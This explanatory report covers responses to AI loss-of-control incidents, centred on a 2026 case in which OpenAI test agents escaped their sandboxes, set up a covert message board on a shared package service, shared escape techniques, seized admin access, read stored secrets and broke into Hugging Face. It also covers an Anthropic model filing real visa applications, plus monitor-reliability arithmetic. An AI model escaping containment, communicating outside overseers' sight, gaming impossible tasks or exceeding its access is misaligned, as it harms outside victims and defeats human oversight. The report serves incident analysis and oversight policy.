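# After the first warning: how companies, governments and the public respond to a suspected loss of control over a frontier AI system

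## What counts as a credible warning that control is being lost?

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These companies increasingly run their models as agents, which are software that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human supervision. Loss of control means that the people responsible for such a system can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop it.

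Until recently, loss of control over AI was discussed mostly in research papers and imagined scenarios. It became a practical concern in 2026, when agents in training or testing began to act on systems that belonged to other people. In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that the four companies disclosed between July and October, and thinks the true number is probably above 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party.

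A credible warning is evidence of a possible loss of control that is strong enough for a careful person to act on before the loss is confirmed. This standard is hard to apply, partly because specialists disagree about what loss of control is.

### Degrees of loss of control

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The definition leaves open how badly oversight must fail and whether people can later recover it.

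Two definitions with wide expert backing set different thresholds for loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report uses the term only for systems outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In a playbook for the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out that a model that cheats on a test arguably already meets the EU definition, while no system on the market at the time plausibly met the report's.

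They propose three degrees instead. Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain, such as when a coding agent wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. Bounded loss of control means great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps with heavy losses. Their example is a published scenario, CyberChain Reaction, in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports barely function, and people eventually take the machines offline. Strict loss of control means maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction.

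The boundaries come from a review of 130 works, in which Stix and colleagues found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions. They kept the 12 detailed enough to estimate an economic cost. Eight fell under Bounded and four, all extinctions, under Strict. None had an estimated cost below about $1.4 billion, the inflation-adjusted loss at which a 2011 US government assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. The playbook therefore leaves Deviation outside loss of control proper.

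The degrees are hard to apply on the day of an incident because the team used the same dollar estimate for both of the playbook's axes, severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). An agent that nobody can switch off but that has so far done ten thousand dollars of damage has no obvious place on such a chart, yet it is the most important case for a warning system to catch. Stix and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty, noting that control may be lost gradually and that some contained Deviations may be early signs of something worse. Judging by the publicly known damage, the incidents of 2026 look like Deviations. Deciding whether they were also warnings requires a smaller unit of analysis than "loss of control".

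### Control incidents, cybersecurity incidents and near-misses

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA supplied that unit in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published on 16 October 2026. NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency that also works on the security of government systems, and CISA is the civilian cyber-defence agency. The guidance is voluntary. It uses the term "super intelligence" because a recent executive order directs agencies to write that in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

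The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or to keep humans in oversight. It need not affect anyone outside the company. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives an example. Anthropic had a model fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. A conventional security team would have had no intrusion to report, even though the model had moved from a test to a live government process.

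A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, whereas a control incident originates with the AI system. One event can be both. The Hugging Face break-in was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. But NIST, NSA and CISA also list control incidents that involve no hacking, such as an agent moving physical machinery or making a payment without authorisation.

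A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Suppose an agent obtains working credentials for a live system it was never meant to reach, and the run ends before it uses them. No limit has failed in a way that matters to outsiders, but the agent may use such credentials in the next run. Hoefer argues for collecting near-misses because they can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows what failed once.

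The word "uninstructed" excludes actions that an outsider directed. If an attacker hides commands in a web page that the agent reads (a prompt injection), or has planted a secret trigger in the model, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. The practical reason is that the two cases need different repairs. Responders to a hijacking need to shut out the attacker. If nobody directed the action, the fault lies in the model, its training or its task, and other copies of the model may well repeat the action.

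NIST staff had been working towards this distinction since at least May, when *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) separated incidents in which an AI system is attacked from those in which it does harm. The second category included both criminal misuse and malfunction. The October definition excludes criminal misuse of a chatbot and no longer requires harm, so an agent's harmless trespass now counts.

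The TechRadar piece objects that this leaves victims exposed. An organisation attacked by an AI agent cares little whether a person was steering it, and at first often cannot tell. Hugging Face disclosed a compromise by an AI agent before OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Incidents are classified this way after an investigation, which is too late for a warning. The agencies also set no threshold for "significant" and list severity scores as future work, which for now leaves much of the judgement to the company.

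### What can serve as evidence

An odd log entry, such as a connection to an address unrelated to the task, can have many innocent causes. It is still useful evidence because the agent did not write it, as long as the agent cannot alter the log. The agencies therefore recommend tamper-resistant, time-stamped records, according to the lawyers' summary in National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. TechRadar's contributor goes further and suggests relying on the logs of the system the agent acted on, and treating the agent's own account as an unverified claim.

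Alerts usually come from another AI model that monitors the agents. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reports that Chris Painter, president of the independent evaluator METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI systems for this work because of the volume of data. The agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone. They want humans to verify key facts and a model from a different family to cross-check them. The absence of an alert is also weak evidence that no escape has occurred. Johnson reports that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer.

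An advantage of failed evaluations is that researchers can repeat them. Passed evaluations are less informative because models may behave differently under test, as Somani and colleagues warn. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a February 2026 report by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, collects evidence that models can adjust their behaviour when they detect an evaluation and can conceal their reasoning from the tools researchers use to inspect it.

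That second finding bears on what people loosely call a confession. Many models generate written reasoning before they act, and a passage that sets out a plan to leave the permitted environment is evidence of why the agent acted, which no network log can provide. The absence of such a passage is much less informative. A victim's report documents an effect on a real system, but it may come weeks late and offers little evidence of the agent's reasons. Any of these signs is much stronger when a different kind of sign supports it. For example, a strange connection in the log is hard to dismiss as a glitch if it matches a line in the reasoning.

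### Grading a warning

Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors borrow the "indications and warning" method from intelligence agencies. An indicator is a behaviour that would in theory signal loss of control, and an indication is documented evidence that the behaviour is occurring. They name seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (competent pursuit of the wrong goal in a new situation) and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. They then combine the indications to set a warning level.

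| Level | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or live use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in live use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Several live incidents with a consistent pattern across deployments |
| 4 | Widespread live incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
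| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

A failed evaluation is a Level 1 warning. A log entry or an alert from a live product would reach Level 2 if the behaviour matches an indicator, and Level 3 once the same pattern appears across deployments. A victim's report can establish measurable harm, and a passage of the model's reasoning can reveal strategic concealment. Both are Level 4 conditions. It is unclear whether one Level 4 condition is enough or all must hold, so the same incident could be rated at very different levels.

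The incidents of 2026 also fit the scheme poorly, because its levels separate controlled tests from live use, and these agents started in tests and ended up on live systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* applied the institute's method to the cases that Hugging Face and OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had reported. It found a "concerning convergence of behaviors", including deception and unauthorised resource acquisition, which is closer to the language of Level 4 than of Level 1.

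The levels mostly describe the state of the whole field. Verma, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on the report, presents them as a way for policymakers to identify when to pause, take stock and intervene. They are less helpful to an engineer responding to a single alert, and Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds anywhere for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Stix and colleagues worry that "crying wolf" over minor events would breed scepticism about serious ones. The amount of evidence needed probably depends on the response. Thin evidence should be enough to halt a test run, since this causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, but announcing that a system is beyond control requires much more.

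### Four dates and five actors

Any account of an incident needs four dates: when the event occurred, when someone detected it, when the company notified a government or a victim, and when the public learned of it. On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Anthropic, the tip went undetected for 72 days, until late September. The company told the police in early October, and the press had reported it by 9 October.

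The disclosure lag, the time between when a company first detects an incident and when it discloses it publicly, was therefore under two weeks, although 83 days had passed since the event. Hoefer reports that the police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the incident. Both figures are fair, but they measure different failures, one of monitoring and one of candour. In other cases the delay came at a different stage. For example, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, according to TechRadar.

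Five kinds of actor appear at these dates:

- The company builds and runs the system, and it alone can usually stop it.
- Its board of directors oversees the executives and can overrule or replace them.
- An independent evaluator, such as METR, is an outside organisation that tests models or investigates incidents.
- A national institute, such as UK AISI, tests frontier models on behalf of a government.
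- A regulator, such as the European Commission's AI Office, supervises companies under a law.

### The argument over "rogue"

The news story *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) calls these agents "rogue" in its headline, while the guidance it covers calls them "uninstructed". Many outlets had already written in July that OpenAI's models had gone rogue. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected at the time in remarks reported by Common Dreams. She argued that "rogue" and "loss of human control" produce groupthink, because people cannot tell autonomy from "faulty reward functions" on a task that the company itself assigned. A reward function is the score that a system learns to raise.

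Much of what happened in July supports her view. OpenAI had set its models to score as high as possible on a test of hacking skill and had made them less likely to refuse such work. On this reading, the fault lies with a badly specified task and weak containment, and describing the machine as rebellious draws attention away from the people who designed both. Anthropic blamed its own incidents mainly on operational failures.

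Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute, draws a different lesson from the same facts, that "no one has to misuse an AI for the AI to cause harm". Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called the break-in "a quintessential warning shot", meaning an incident that shows a danger is real while doing limited damage. That phrase is also slightly misleading, because a literal warning shot is deliberate and nobody intended this incident.

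Even if Khlaaf is right about the cause, the case for alarm is no weaker. The federal definition of a control incident does not mention motive, and NIST, NSA and CISA expressly include cases in which an agent exploits a weakness caused by human error. Raunak and Cihon had also listed reward hacking, in which a system raises its score by means its designers did not intend, as a malfunction that can cause an incident. Khlaaf's objection to the phrase "loss of control" is harder to answer, because the phrase implies that people could no longer reliably direct, limit or stop the system, and an agent's trespass does not prove that by itself. "Uninstructed" is a clumsy word, but it means only that nobody told the agent to do what it did, which investigators can check against the task instructions and the logs.

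## What happened between the first signal and the public admission at OpenAI?

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 gives an unusually detailed record of the Hugging Face break-in. It dates many of the agents' actions to the minute but is much vaguer about what OpenAI's staff did. An internal team noticed trouble "around the same time" as an event on 26 May, but OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom it told. The table of key events at the end of the report omits that sighting. It also omits two later decisions, to let a test continue on 27 June and to restart testing on 7 July, which appear only in the body of the text.

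The agents escaped by exploiting flaws in a shared service that supplied them with software packages. They also used the service to leave each other messages.

### From the first note to the first alert

In May OpenAI was training new research models in closed environments, many of which gave agents no internet access and no way to communicate with each other. On 12 May an agent that was missing a file for its task left a note on a shared service, asking any agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, and the service became an improvised message board. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed. Anyone who read the first note could have worked out that agents meant to be isolated had found a way to communicate, but a request for a missing file would not have looked like an emergency.

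The next day an agent searched Hugging Face for the same file, using a Hugging Face user's login token that was already exposed on the internet. OpenAI disclosed this in August. In September The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* described the findings of Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher. He found evidence that agents had also taken over two user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, apparently to test the network for ways in. He and the researchers who checked his work saw no evidence of a breach. Nothing suggests that OpenAI detected this activity at the time.

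On 26 May agents used the shared service to reach the internet. Around then, the internal team saw an agent using the message board, along with instances of forbidden internet access. This is the earliest known credible warning that people at OpenAI had. They could have inferred from it that the limit keeping agents apart and the limit keeping them offline had both failed, but not that agents would attack a particular company seven weeks later.

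OpenAI does not mention any decision made in response to the sighting. On 11 June it began training another experimental model, described as "highly persistent", which had access to the same service. The programmer Willison (2026) gives that date in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. The new model appears to be the one that later drove the attack. OpenAI confirms that the model behind the attack was in training while the message board and the unintended internet access were available.

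The first alert came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. They also found that the agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not need to stop.

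OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. One plausible reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so an alert about hacking may have looked like a sign that the test was working. But the responders had already found the agents operating outside the test. They also seem to have missed the more serious fact that agents had obtained administrator access to the shared service the previous evening. OpenAI discovered this only on 5 July. It is unclear whether the on-call staff knew about the sighting in May. If they didn't, they could have mistaken a month-old problem for a one-off.

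### The restart on 7 July

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the shared service and it went down. On 5 July the staff restoring it noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident. This time the evidence was hard to misread, because an intruder had administrator control of the service. The responders evidently knew that the agents were the intruders, since they revoked the agents' credentials. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. On 7 July OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations.

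According to OpenAI, the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". Yet on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the blog post that accompanied OpenAI's technical report, adds that the rebuild had the side effect of clearing the board. Staff had therefore cleared the agents' means of communication while the leaders in charge did not know it existed.

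OpenAI closed the hole and removed the intruders, which would have been a sensible response to an outside attacker. But these intruders were its own models, which it was about to give the same kind of test again, and the repair did not change their tendency to look for holes. OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their limits, which made a repeat more likely. Even without knowing about the message board, the leaders could have inferred on 6 July that agents had seized a server without being told to, and that nobody had yet explained why. The agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon.

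### A customer's enquiry

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, obtained working credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Roughly 700 agents took part, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI was unaware of the intrusion, which Hugging Face's security staff detected and shut down.

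On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) publicly reported an intrusion driven "end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it. Its staff considered whether it was a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an openly available model without safeguards, but they did not mention the possibility that the attack came from a test at an AI company.

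The disclosure contained some clues for readers at OpenAI. The attacking agents seemed to run on software designed for security research, and they had worked over a weekend from many short-lived sandboxes, which are isolated computers for running untrusted code. OpenAI had been running hacking agents in sandboxes that same weekend. An employee who knew this and what responders had found on 5 July had good reason to check whether OpenAI's agents had been in contact with Hugging Face. But the clues also fitted many other suspects, so it would be unfair to say that OpenAI ignored an accusation.

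OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Sources disagree about the date. In the "Initial Response" part of the technical report, OpenAI dates the enquiry to 17 July, the day after the disclosure. Willison lists it under 16 July, perhaps only because he grouped it with the announcement that prompted it. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters investigation by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai published on 24 July, puts the companies' first communication about the hack on or around 20 July, citing the Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and three other people.

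The best date is probably 17 July. OpenAI gives that date explicitly in its report, and both the report and Willison's timeline distinguish the customer enquiry from the contact between investigators on 20 July. Wolf may never have heard about a routine question from a customer, in which case his recollection would be correct for the conversation between investigators. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters article contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked what they were.

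OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a monitoring tool detected unusual requests in the company's internal systems. Agents had turned back to those systems after 13 July, and the alert was unrelated to Hugging Face. Responders linked the requests to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours before then, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. The on-call staff had also had to decide whether to stop a run 22 days earlier, and had let it continue.

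On 20 July, three days after asking whether it was a victim, OpenAI learned that it was the source of the break-in at Hugging Face. Responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the break-in, and that its own investigation had found the same outside account and the address of an OpenAI server.

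The public knew none of this yet. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published that day, noted that Hugging Face had not attributed the attack to anyone. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI was meanwhile giving details of a different escape, in which a pre-release model left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub before OpenAI paused it.

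### From the admission to the full account

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It said they had been taking a test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and it called its findings preliminary. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted the chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote of "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity "internally", which was true of the 19 July alert. But it gave no dates for events inside the company, so readers could not tell that this discovery came three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

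OpenAI was still working on containment. By 23 July it had reports that everything involving this family of models was shut down, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack. On 28 July it told the public that it had deactivated this model. The next day staff found and shut down another saved version from the same family.

Information came out slowly. On 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident. The next day the company promised a technical report but gave no date for it, according to Fortune (2026). The Reuters investigation, published the same day, supplied much of the missing information. Satter and colleagues reported that OpenAI had not realised its role until after Hugging Face's disclosure, and that an agent had earlier left notes on how to escape the company's constraints. OpenAI's later account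 supports the claim about timing and confirms that agents had been swapping escape techniques on the message board.

At the end of July Hugging Face published a 23-page technical account, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the public still did not know when OpenAI had realised that its models were responsible. In the bullet points, OpenAI explained that the "pre-release model" it had mentioned on 21 July was an internal prototype it had never intended to release. It also acknowledged that the agents had used accounts on four other services.

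In a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, OpenAI traced the story back to May, covering the first notes, the internet access and the July outage. Willison's timeline of the talk includes neither the internal team's sighting nor the 27 June alert. Both became public in the technical report of 26 August, 36 days after the admission, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with them. OpenAI's shorter blog post, which more people probably read, mentions the May sighting but omits the decision of 27 June.

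OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done well before it disclosed what its staff had known. One innocent explanation is that investigators can reconstruct an agent's actions from logs but must interview employees to find out what they knew and whom they told. But what employees knew and whom they told also exposes a company to the most blame, and OpenAI's outside lawyers took part in the response from early on. The published evidence does not show which consideration mattered more.

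Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. OpenAI says its review of how staff responded to the early signs is unfinished. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, were looking at the agents' behaviour and did not examine the company's own investigation. The public therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's account of what employees knew in May and June.

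### When to start the clock

The disclosure lag depends on when OpenAI first detected the incident, and there are at least four defensible dates for that.

| Starting date | What people at OpenAI knew by then | Days to 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May (approximate) | A team had seen the message board and forbidden internet access | 56 |
| 27 June | On-call staff had traced suspicious network activity to agents in a hacking test | 24 |
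| 5 July | Responders had found that agents controlled the shared service | 16 |
| 20 July | Investigators had linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in | 1 |

When OpenAI detected the incident depends on how the incident is defined. If it was the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI detected it on 20 July and disclosed it very quickly. But the definition of a control incident that NIST, NSA and CISA adopted in October does not require an outside victim. Under that definition, the team that saw agents breaching their limits in late May had arguably detected one. OpenAI could not have applied the definition in May, but it could still recognise that agents were using the internet without permission.

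OpenAI took longer than 56 days to disclose the events of May, because it did not include them in what it disclosed on 21 July. It first described them at Black Hat, 71 days after 26 May. After 92 days, it revealed that its staff had noticed them. The decision of 27 June stayed private for 60 days.

OpenAI deserves some credit for the one-day figure, because it accepted responsibility before it had finished containing the models and while its executives were preparing for a possible stock-market flotation. But by then Hugging Face also knew, and had already promised its users that it would keep sharing what it learned, so OpenAI could not have kept the matter quiet for long. OpenAI's handling of the events in May and June, which no outsider knew about, is better evidence of how it treats a problem that only its own staff can see. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI had acknowledged some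 other incidents only after third parties made them public.

For the earlier dates, the time OpenAI took to stop the agent may be a better measure than the time it took to tell the public. Few people would expect a company to make an announcement every time an agent reaches a forbidden website, but they might reasonably expect it to stop the agent. OpenAI began halting the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, 22 days after the first alert and about 54 days after the first sighting. Those delays are harder to defend than the delay in telling the public, because an earlier halt could have prevented the break-in.

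### Hindsight or negligence

OpenAI described its failure in two slightly different ways on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post, it wrote that they "should have", and that weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early warnings contributed to the incident. By writing "should", OpenAI conceded that it fell short of a standard, not just that an earlier response was possible.

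People who know the outcome of an event tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A charge of negligence therefore has to rest on what the staff knew at the time and how burdensome a precaution would have been. On that basis, OpenAI has a reasonable defence for some of its conduct. It describes the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation, so responders had no precedent. Models often cheat on tests, usually by harmless means such as looking up an answer. The software's maker also did not know about the flaws that let the agents out in July, so the repairs of 5 and 6 July could not have covered them.

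The defence is most persuasive for May. One team saw something odd, nobody is known to have been harmed, and the public does not know how much the team understood. Wiedermann-Moeller calls the Hugging Face probing of 13 May a missed opportunity to prevent the July attack, and Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, calls it a "clear warning sign". They may well be right about the consequences. But OpenAI apparently never saw the probing, so their criticism concerns how well it was monitoring its agents, not whether staff ignored a warning they had received.

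The decision of 27 June is harder to excuse, because the responders had diagnosed the problem correctly and pausing an internal test would have caused little disruption. Still, the on-call staff gave their advice on a single day, possibly without knowing what another team had seen, and careful people make mistakes in those conditions.

OpenAI's decision to restart the tests on 7 July is the hardest to defend. By then it knew that agents had taken administrator control of one of its servers. The outage had already interrupted the agents' work, so OpenAI only had to keep the tests off for longer. The agents had already exceeded their limits once and nobody had changed them since, which was reason enough to wait, even without predicting an attack on Hugging Face or knowing about the next software flaw. ExploitGym's creators had also suggested that some of its tasks might be impossible, and impossible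 tasks had set off the first misbehaviour in May. After the attack, OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. It could have counted the unsolved tasks before the restart.

OpenAI uses other AI systems to check its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It says that if its current monitoring system had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that it was attacking a third party with a leaked token and called this "arguably unauthorized".

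However, this is weaker evidence than it sounds. OpenAI ran the test itself after the incident, using monitors it had improved with lessons from the incident to catch exactly this behaviour. The test therefore doesn't show how the July version would have performed. The claim also counts against the company in one respect, because OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents but had not applied them to these evaluations, where it had deliberately lowered other safeguards.

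An earlier alert would also not have been enough without someone willing to act on it. On 27 June the alert worked and the responders identified its cause, but the test continued. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

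## How does a warning reach a company's leaders and board?

An engineer who sees an agent acting outside its limits often cannot judge alone what this means, and may lack the authority to stop an expensive run. Someone then has to escalate the warning to people with more authority. It usually goes from a monitor or an employee to an on-call team, then to executives who can interrupt the work, and finally to the board. The warning can stop at any of these points, and the people further up may never learn of it.

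### From the monitor to the executives

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company intends to comply with Californian and European AI law, describes the first steps. Staff may learn of a possible incident through automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator or the press. They then follow an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan to decide whether the event counts as an incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. The public framework does not include a severity scale for incidents or specify when staff must tell an executive or a board member.

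OpenAI has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. An agent that breaks into a server during a test could fall under both plans, and each team may reasonably assume that the other is in charge. OpenAI conceded in its August technical report that such behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories". Recognising it can take specialists in security, safety, training and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). An unnamed internal team made the sighting in May, whereas a security tool raised the alert of 27 June, after which on-call staff let the test continue. Nothing published shows that the two groups shared their findings.

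Responsibilities may have become more scattered since. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

The number of alerts is also a problem. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents involving the two companies' models, according to an Axios report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. Many were failed attempts or did no real-world harm. People who handle harmless alerts all day come to expect the next one to be harmless too. An agreed threshold for escalating alerts would help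 them. In 2025, Somani and colleagues urged developers to write clear escalation protocols and rehearse them, but OpenAI announced only after the Hugging Face attack that it was developing severity-based triggers for misbehaving models.

A warning can also reach senior executives without leading to action. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation available from DT Next, reports that months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company did not add any security in response. Employees also told the newspaper that Greg Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer,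 made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved.

An OpenAI spokesman said that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. The employees are anonymous, so it is hard to know how specific their warning was. But if the account is right, better detection would not have helped, because the executives had the warning and prioritized the release date. In DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, a former OpenAI safety employee repeats an allegation that the company pressed staff to limit an investigation into a different incident. OpenAI disputes the allegation.

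Executives can make this kind of mistake without being reckless. A pause has an immediate downside that somebody has to justify. The loss it prevents is uncertain, and nobody sees that loss if the pause works.

### How much a single alarm is worth

A simplified example with assumed figures shows why a sensible person might dismiss an alarm from a good monitor. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 involves a real escape, and a monitor flags 90% of real escapes and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other runs.

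If a million runs included 100 escapes, the monitor would flag 90 of them, along with about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless runs. Only 90 of the roughly 5,090 flags would be real, so a single flag would imply about a 1.8% chance of an escape. The chance is this low because escapes are so rare.

If a second monitor has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, both monitors would flag 81 of the 100 escapes but only about 25 of the harmless runs. A run flagged by both therefore has an 81 in 106 chance of being an escape, or about 76%. Each flag multiplies the odds of an escape by 180 (90% divided by 0.5%), so odds of 1 to 9,999 become 180 to 9,999 after one flag and 32,400 to 9,999 after two.

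How likely must an escape be before it makes sense to stop? Let *p* be the chance that the escape is real, *C* the cost of stopping and *L* the loss that stopping would avert if it is real. Stopping costs *C* whatever the truth turns out to be. Continuing has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Stopping is the better choice when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / *L*

If pausing a short test costs $50,000 and would avert a $10 million loss, the threshold for pausing is a 0.5% chance that the alarm is real, and one flag is enough. If the pause would instead interrupt a large training run at a cost of $1 million, the threshold is 10%, and the responder should look for a second flag. In this example, a single flag justifies stopping whenever the loss averted is more than about 57 times the cost, so a responder can be right to stop a run even if the alarm is 98% likely to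 be false. Pausing the short test after every flag would mean about 5,090 pauses per million runs, which would cost around $255 million in total and avert about $900 million in losses.

The threshold depends heavily on whose losses count. If $9 million of the $10 million loss would fall on outsiders, a company that counts only its own $1 million would set its threshold at 5% instead of 0.5% and let the test continue after one flag. This is a reason not to leave the threshold entirely to the company, even if its executives calculate perfectly.

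A responder can also investigate before deciding, an option the simple rule leaves out. Investigating first is often sensible, but the agent may keep acting in the meantime, as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July.

The 76% figure is right only if the monitors make independent mistakes, and they often won't. Two AI monitors with similar training may misread the same harmless log in the same way. The table shows what happens if the second monitor still catches 90% of the escapes the first one caught, but tends to repeat the first one's false alarms.

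| Chance that the second monitor repeats a false alarm | Chance of a real escape after two flags |
|---|---|
| 0.5% (independent mistakes) | 76% |
| 5% | 24% |
| 20% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 3.1% |

If the second monitor is a copy of the first, its flag adds no information and the chance stays at 1.8%. This is why the US agencies advise cross-checking an AI monitor with a model from a different family.

The starting figure matters just as much. A rate of 1 in 10,000 might suit a company that has never seen an escape. If responders know that agents in the same test have already seized a server, something like 1 in 100 may be more realistic, and a single flag then implies about a 65% chance of an escape. Knowing about earlier incidents can therefore be nearly as useful as a second monitor. If the on-call staff in June had not heard about the sighting in May, they in effect started from too low a figure,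 and continuing the test would have seemed more reasonable than it was.

### What directors may know and do

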